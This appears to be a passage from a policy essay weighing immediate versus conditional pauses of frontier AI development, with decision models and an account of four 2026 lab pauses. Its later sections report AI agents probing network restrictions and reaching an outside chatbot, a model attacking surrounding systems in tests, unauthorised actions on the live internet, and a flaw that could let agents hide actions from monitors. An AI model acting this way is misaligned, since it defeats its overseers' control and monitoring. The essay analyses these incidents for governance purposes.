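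Warnings can also make things worse. Bostrom says one way a campaign for a pause could backfire is by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance, which could intensify the race between countries. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing those who gave the warnings. People could also stop believing them if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, which would make a later, more useful pause harder to arrange.

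Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by giving a separate estimate for each policy. An expert who says "30 per cent without new policies and 5 per cent with strict ones" doesn't have to change her answer when the government acts. Her estimates will still be hard to check, because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

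## Is it better to pause now or to commit to pausing on a signal?

While people look for better evidence of how dangerous frontier AI is, a government can stop development and restart it if the danger turns out to be small, or it can let development continue and commit in advance to pausing if a specified signal appears. The better choice depends on what people will learn in the meantime and which mistakes they could still correct.

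### Steps that nobody can take back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on unspoiled land. Someone who builds this year cannot restore the land if it turns out to have been worth more untouched, while someone who waits can still build next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting can therefore be right even when building now has a positive expected value. The gain from being able to decide later, with more information, is called option value.

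In an invented example, a country can launch a much stronger AI model today or wait a year. The model has a 75 per cent chance of being safe and bringing 100 units of benefit, and a 25 per cent chance of doing 200 units of harm. Launching now has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200, or 25 units. Waiting reduces the benefit to 90 units, but researchers find out whether the model is safe. The country would then launch only a safe model, so waiting has an expected value of 0.75 × 90, or 67.5 units.

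The whole advantage comes from what researchers learn during the year. If they learned nothing, a launch at the end of it would be worth 17.5 units, and the country should launch now.

Supporters of an immediate pause often reason this way about superintelligence, because people might be unable to switch off an AI that outmatched them. But a lost lead may also be irreversible, so option value can favour either pausing or launching. Suppose a rival could take a permanent lead during the year of waiting, leaving the country with a loss of 50 units. If the chance of this is above 36 per cent, the country does better to launch now.

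Extinction is permanent, but a country that falls behind can sometimes catch up, as the waiting leader does in Gan's model, unless its rival has permanently shut it out. A pause can also be hard to undo, and Matthew Barnett warned of this using the example of German nuclear power. The option-value case for pausing now is strongest when the nearest rival is far behind and governments could easily end the pause.

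### How fast to go while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models an economy in which many industries choose between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Misuse of the new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If they start with a 25 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster in one year out of five, their estimate falls to about 10 per cent after five years without one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt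 it more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt it too fast because they don't bear all the damage.

In the basic model, people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. If they learned mainly from use, slow adoption would slow their learning, and faster adoption could be better as long as they could reverse it. Years without an incident are also weak evidence about a danger that appears only above some level of capability, or one that an AI system can hide. Because the basic model is about adoption, it supports slow deployment more directly than a halt to training.

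In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo consider a developer that learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits and repeatedly decides whether to continue. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, and wants the rule with the best worst-case result. That rule leaves development untaxed up to a fixed limit and stops it there. Below the limit, the developer remains as responsive as possible to bad news. The limit protects against a developer that keeps going because weak evidence steadily makes it a little more optimistic.

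The two papers give different advice about the early stages because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns together, while Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer knows more than the regulator. AI companies do know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to add a fixed limit to a conditional pause. Development would then stop at a set level of capability or compute even if tests had shown no warning signs. The regulator would need this limit less if outside evaluators could see everything the company sees.

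### What one alarm should change

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an estimate. Suppose a government thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of future C from the earlier tables, in which people lose control of AI but more time would prevent it. The government has a test that raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where C is true and in 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. The next table shows the average results in 100 such situations.

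| | C is true | C is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| No alarm | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

C is true in 20 of the 35 cases with an alarm, so an alarm raises its probability from 25 to 57 per cent. This is well above the break-even point of about 32 per cent, so the government should pause. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 8 per cent, so development can continue.

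A worse test might raise an alarm in 50 per cent of cases where C is true and in 40 per cent where it isn't. An alarm would then raise the probability of C only to 29 per cent, which is still below the break-even point, so it should not change the decision. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to 34 per cent, just enough to justify a pause. If both tests had the same flaw, the second alarm would add nothing.

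How useful a test is also depends on what people believed before it.

| Test | Probability of C after an alarm | Probability of C without an alarm | Starting estimates for which the result changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent detection, 20 per cent false alarms | 57 per cent | 8 per cent | 10 to 65 per cent |
| 50 per cent detection, 40 per cent false alarms | 29 per cent | 22 per cent | 27 to 36 per cent |

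The middle columns start from 25 per cent. With the better test, someone who starts at 15 per cent and someone who starts at 60 per cent should both pause if there is an alarm and continue if there isn't. They disagree about what to do today, but they could agree to pause if the alarm goes off. This is a strong argument for a conditional pause, because agreeing on the odds could take too long. They would still have to agree on how reliable the test is.

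The break-even point of 32 per cent assumes that a pause after the alarm works as well as a pause today and that preparing for it has no drawbacks. In the earlier portfolio, a late pause scored only 60 in future C, and the preparations lowered the scores in the other futures. With those scores and four equally likely futures, a conditional pause based on the better test averages 66 points, compared with 62.5 for an immediate moratorium and 67.5 for targeted measures alone. At 80 per cent detection, the conditional pause beats targeted measures only if the false-alarm rate is below 8 per cent. So a test may be too inaccurate to justify adopting a conditional pause as policy, even if its alarm would justify a pause.

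Nobody knows these rates for a real test of future C. Researchers can train a model to misbehave on purpose and measure how often a test catches it, but a real danger may look different. If a model recognises tests, the absence of an alarm would also be less reassuring. If detection fell from 80 to 50 per cent while false alarms stayed at 20 per cent, the probability of C given no alarm would rise from 8 to 17 per cent.

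### The case for waiting, and an early scheme

Supporters of conditional pauses think a pause is more useful later, when researchers have more powerful models to study. They also expect clear evidence of danger to make people willing to pause for longer. They think a conditional pause is easier to pass into law because companies wouldn't have to stop anything they are already doing. Many people who oppose an immediate pause also agree that nobody should build an AI known to be very dangerous, which makes a conditional pause easier to pass too. Finally, a conditional pause lets officials judge a model after testing it, whereas a limit on training compute rules the model out before anyone knows what it can do.

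Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed an early version in 2023, when both worked on AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
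4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

The pause also covers the release of the failed model and similar ones, access to similar models already in use, and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett don't want developers to release the weights of frontier models, because nobody could then withdraw access to them. They also advise developers to plan other work for the computers a pause would leave idle and to avoid promising release dates.

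Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or hire the same auditor, who would notify all of them when one model failed its tests. Alternatively, governments could make the tests and pauses compulsory. Agreements among competitors to hold back products may violate antitrust law, though Alaga and Schuett suggest a third party such as an auditor could ease some of these concerns. A law could avoid the problem altogether, but would probably take longest.

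### Late alarms and disputed thresholds

A conditional pause can fail because the signal comes late or because governments take too long to act on it. In Gan's main scenario, if testers raised the alarm at month 12 and governments needed four months to agree, the pause would begin at month 16, when a short pause no longer lowers the total risk. Officials could choose an earlier signal, but they would then have to accept more false alarms.

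Some people who want a pause now also argue that it would give governments practice. They would hire inspectors and gain legal powers that they could use in a later pause, and people would see that pausing is possible. Covid-19 suggests that a first attempt can also make a second one harder. Governments learned how to impose lockdowns and produce vaccines quickly, but many people came to resent the restrictions. An early pause would probably help a later one only if people thought it was fair and useful.

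People may also disagree about whether the signal has appeared. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which is easy to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models, and they leave it to others to set the threshold.

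The companies' safety frameworks don't settle whether to pause now or on a signal either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a framework should pair each danger threshold with the safeguards it requires, and commit the company to pausing if it can't provide them. Most of the twelve companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. All of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and several measured risk relative to their competitors.

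Another objection is that companies will drop their commitments when keeping them would mean losing ground to competitors. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so such a fine would hardly affect whether it keeps its commitments. A company can also avoid the fine by weakening its framework first.

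### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on. The new policy still provides for delay when Anthropic has a significant lead.

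This supports the objection about competition. Anthropic withdrew the pledge apparently without having used it, and for a reason it could have foreseen when it made the promise. The withdrawal was not necessarily cynical, since a pause by one company may achieve little, and Anthropic did pause some work later that year without being bound to. But people who didn't demand a pause in 2023 because they were counting on the pledge no longer had it in 2026, when models were much more capable.

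### Four pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training twice in the second half of 2026.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place |
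| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning |
| OpenAI, announced 25 September | An agent that reached the internet on 20 September | Training, testing and running the most capable models with tools | Until 1 October | The gap closed, and further simulated attacks on the system |
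| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, but a wish to meet a higher standard | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did during the pause. It isolated its training environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by whatever is monitored. It also moved safety research to the new environments first so that this work could resume sooner. OpenAI says the changes were very costly and caused delays.

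The tests that followed were encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The pause should not be credited with the whole difference, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research efforts.

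On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent bypassed its network restrictions. It was supposed to search for information without internet access. When ordinary searches failed, it probed the restrictions, found a way to reach an outside chatbot and asked it for help. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the test two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should stop an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitors detected the problem but the company reacted late, and a conditional pause could fail in the same way.

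OpenAI then paused much more of its work, at first without saying for how long. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether the company would patch the problem or fix its root cause, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming on 1 October.

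OpenAI had set a sensible condition for resuming training, but it decided by itself that it had met the condition, and outsiders could not confirm that the problem was solved. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

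Less is known about Anthropic's summer pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it followed two incidents disclosed in late July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), in one incident that year Mythos 5 acted without permission on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Having teams meet set criteria before they return to their old work is a good idea, but the pause's effect on later risk is unclear.

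Anthropic's delay of its next training run is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. The company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The delay is close to the pause that does best in Gan's model, in which resources move into safety research, but it is much shorter, and Anthropic can continue other work on its models.

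The effect on safety won't be known until January at the earliest. Six weeks is a substantial delay for Anthropic, whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not panic, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

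### What the pauses reveal about triggers

The record is partly reassuring about late signals. OpenAI announced a broad pause five days after the September incident, much faster than a government could pass a law. But in three of the four cases, the warning included an AI agent visibly doing something it shouldn't. A model that hid its behaviour might give no such warning, and a pause triggered by an incident would then start too late or not at all.

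OpenAI's Critical threshold is the best example of a signal chosen in advance. When early evidence suggested that Astra might cross it, the company tightened its controls and delayed parts of the model's development and release until it judged the safeguards sufficient. The threshold covered a specific ability that testers could measure. A threshold for future C would be much harder to write, because people would need to know both that they were about to lose control and that more time would help.

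The pauses are weak evidence of whether companies would stop under strong competitive pressure. They lasted from about a week to a couple of months, and each company kept working on other things. None had the coordinated third step that Alaga and Schuett proposed, since each company's stated reasons concerned its own models. Amodei does expect good practices to spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become more interested in adopting them. A safety test that helps with hiring may spread this way, but a company that paused for a long time could lose its place at the frontier.

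A conditional pause is therefore much more attractive if a law sets the signal, outsiders run the tests, and the company can't resume until those outsiders agree it is safe. People who expect such a law soon have good reason to wait for the signal, unless they already think loss of control is very likely. For those who doubt the law will come in time, the alternative to pausing now is to leave the decision to the companies. In 2026, companies that paused did so for a few weeks, and each judged for itself when it was ready to restart.
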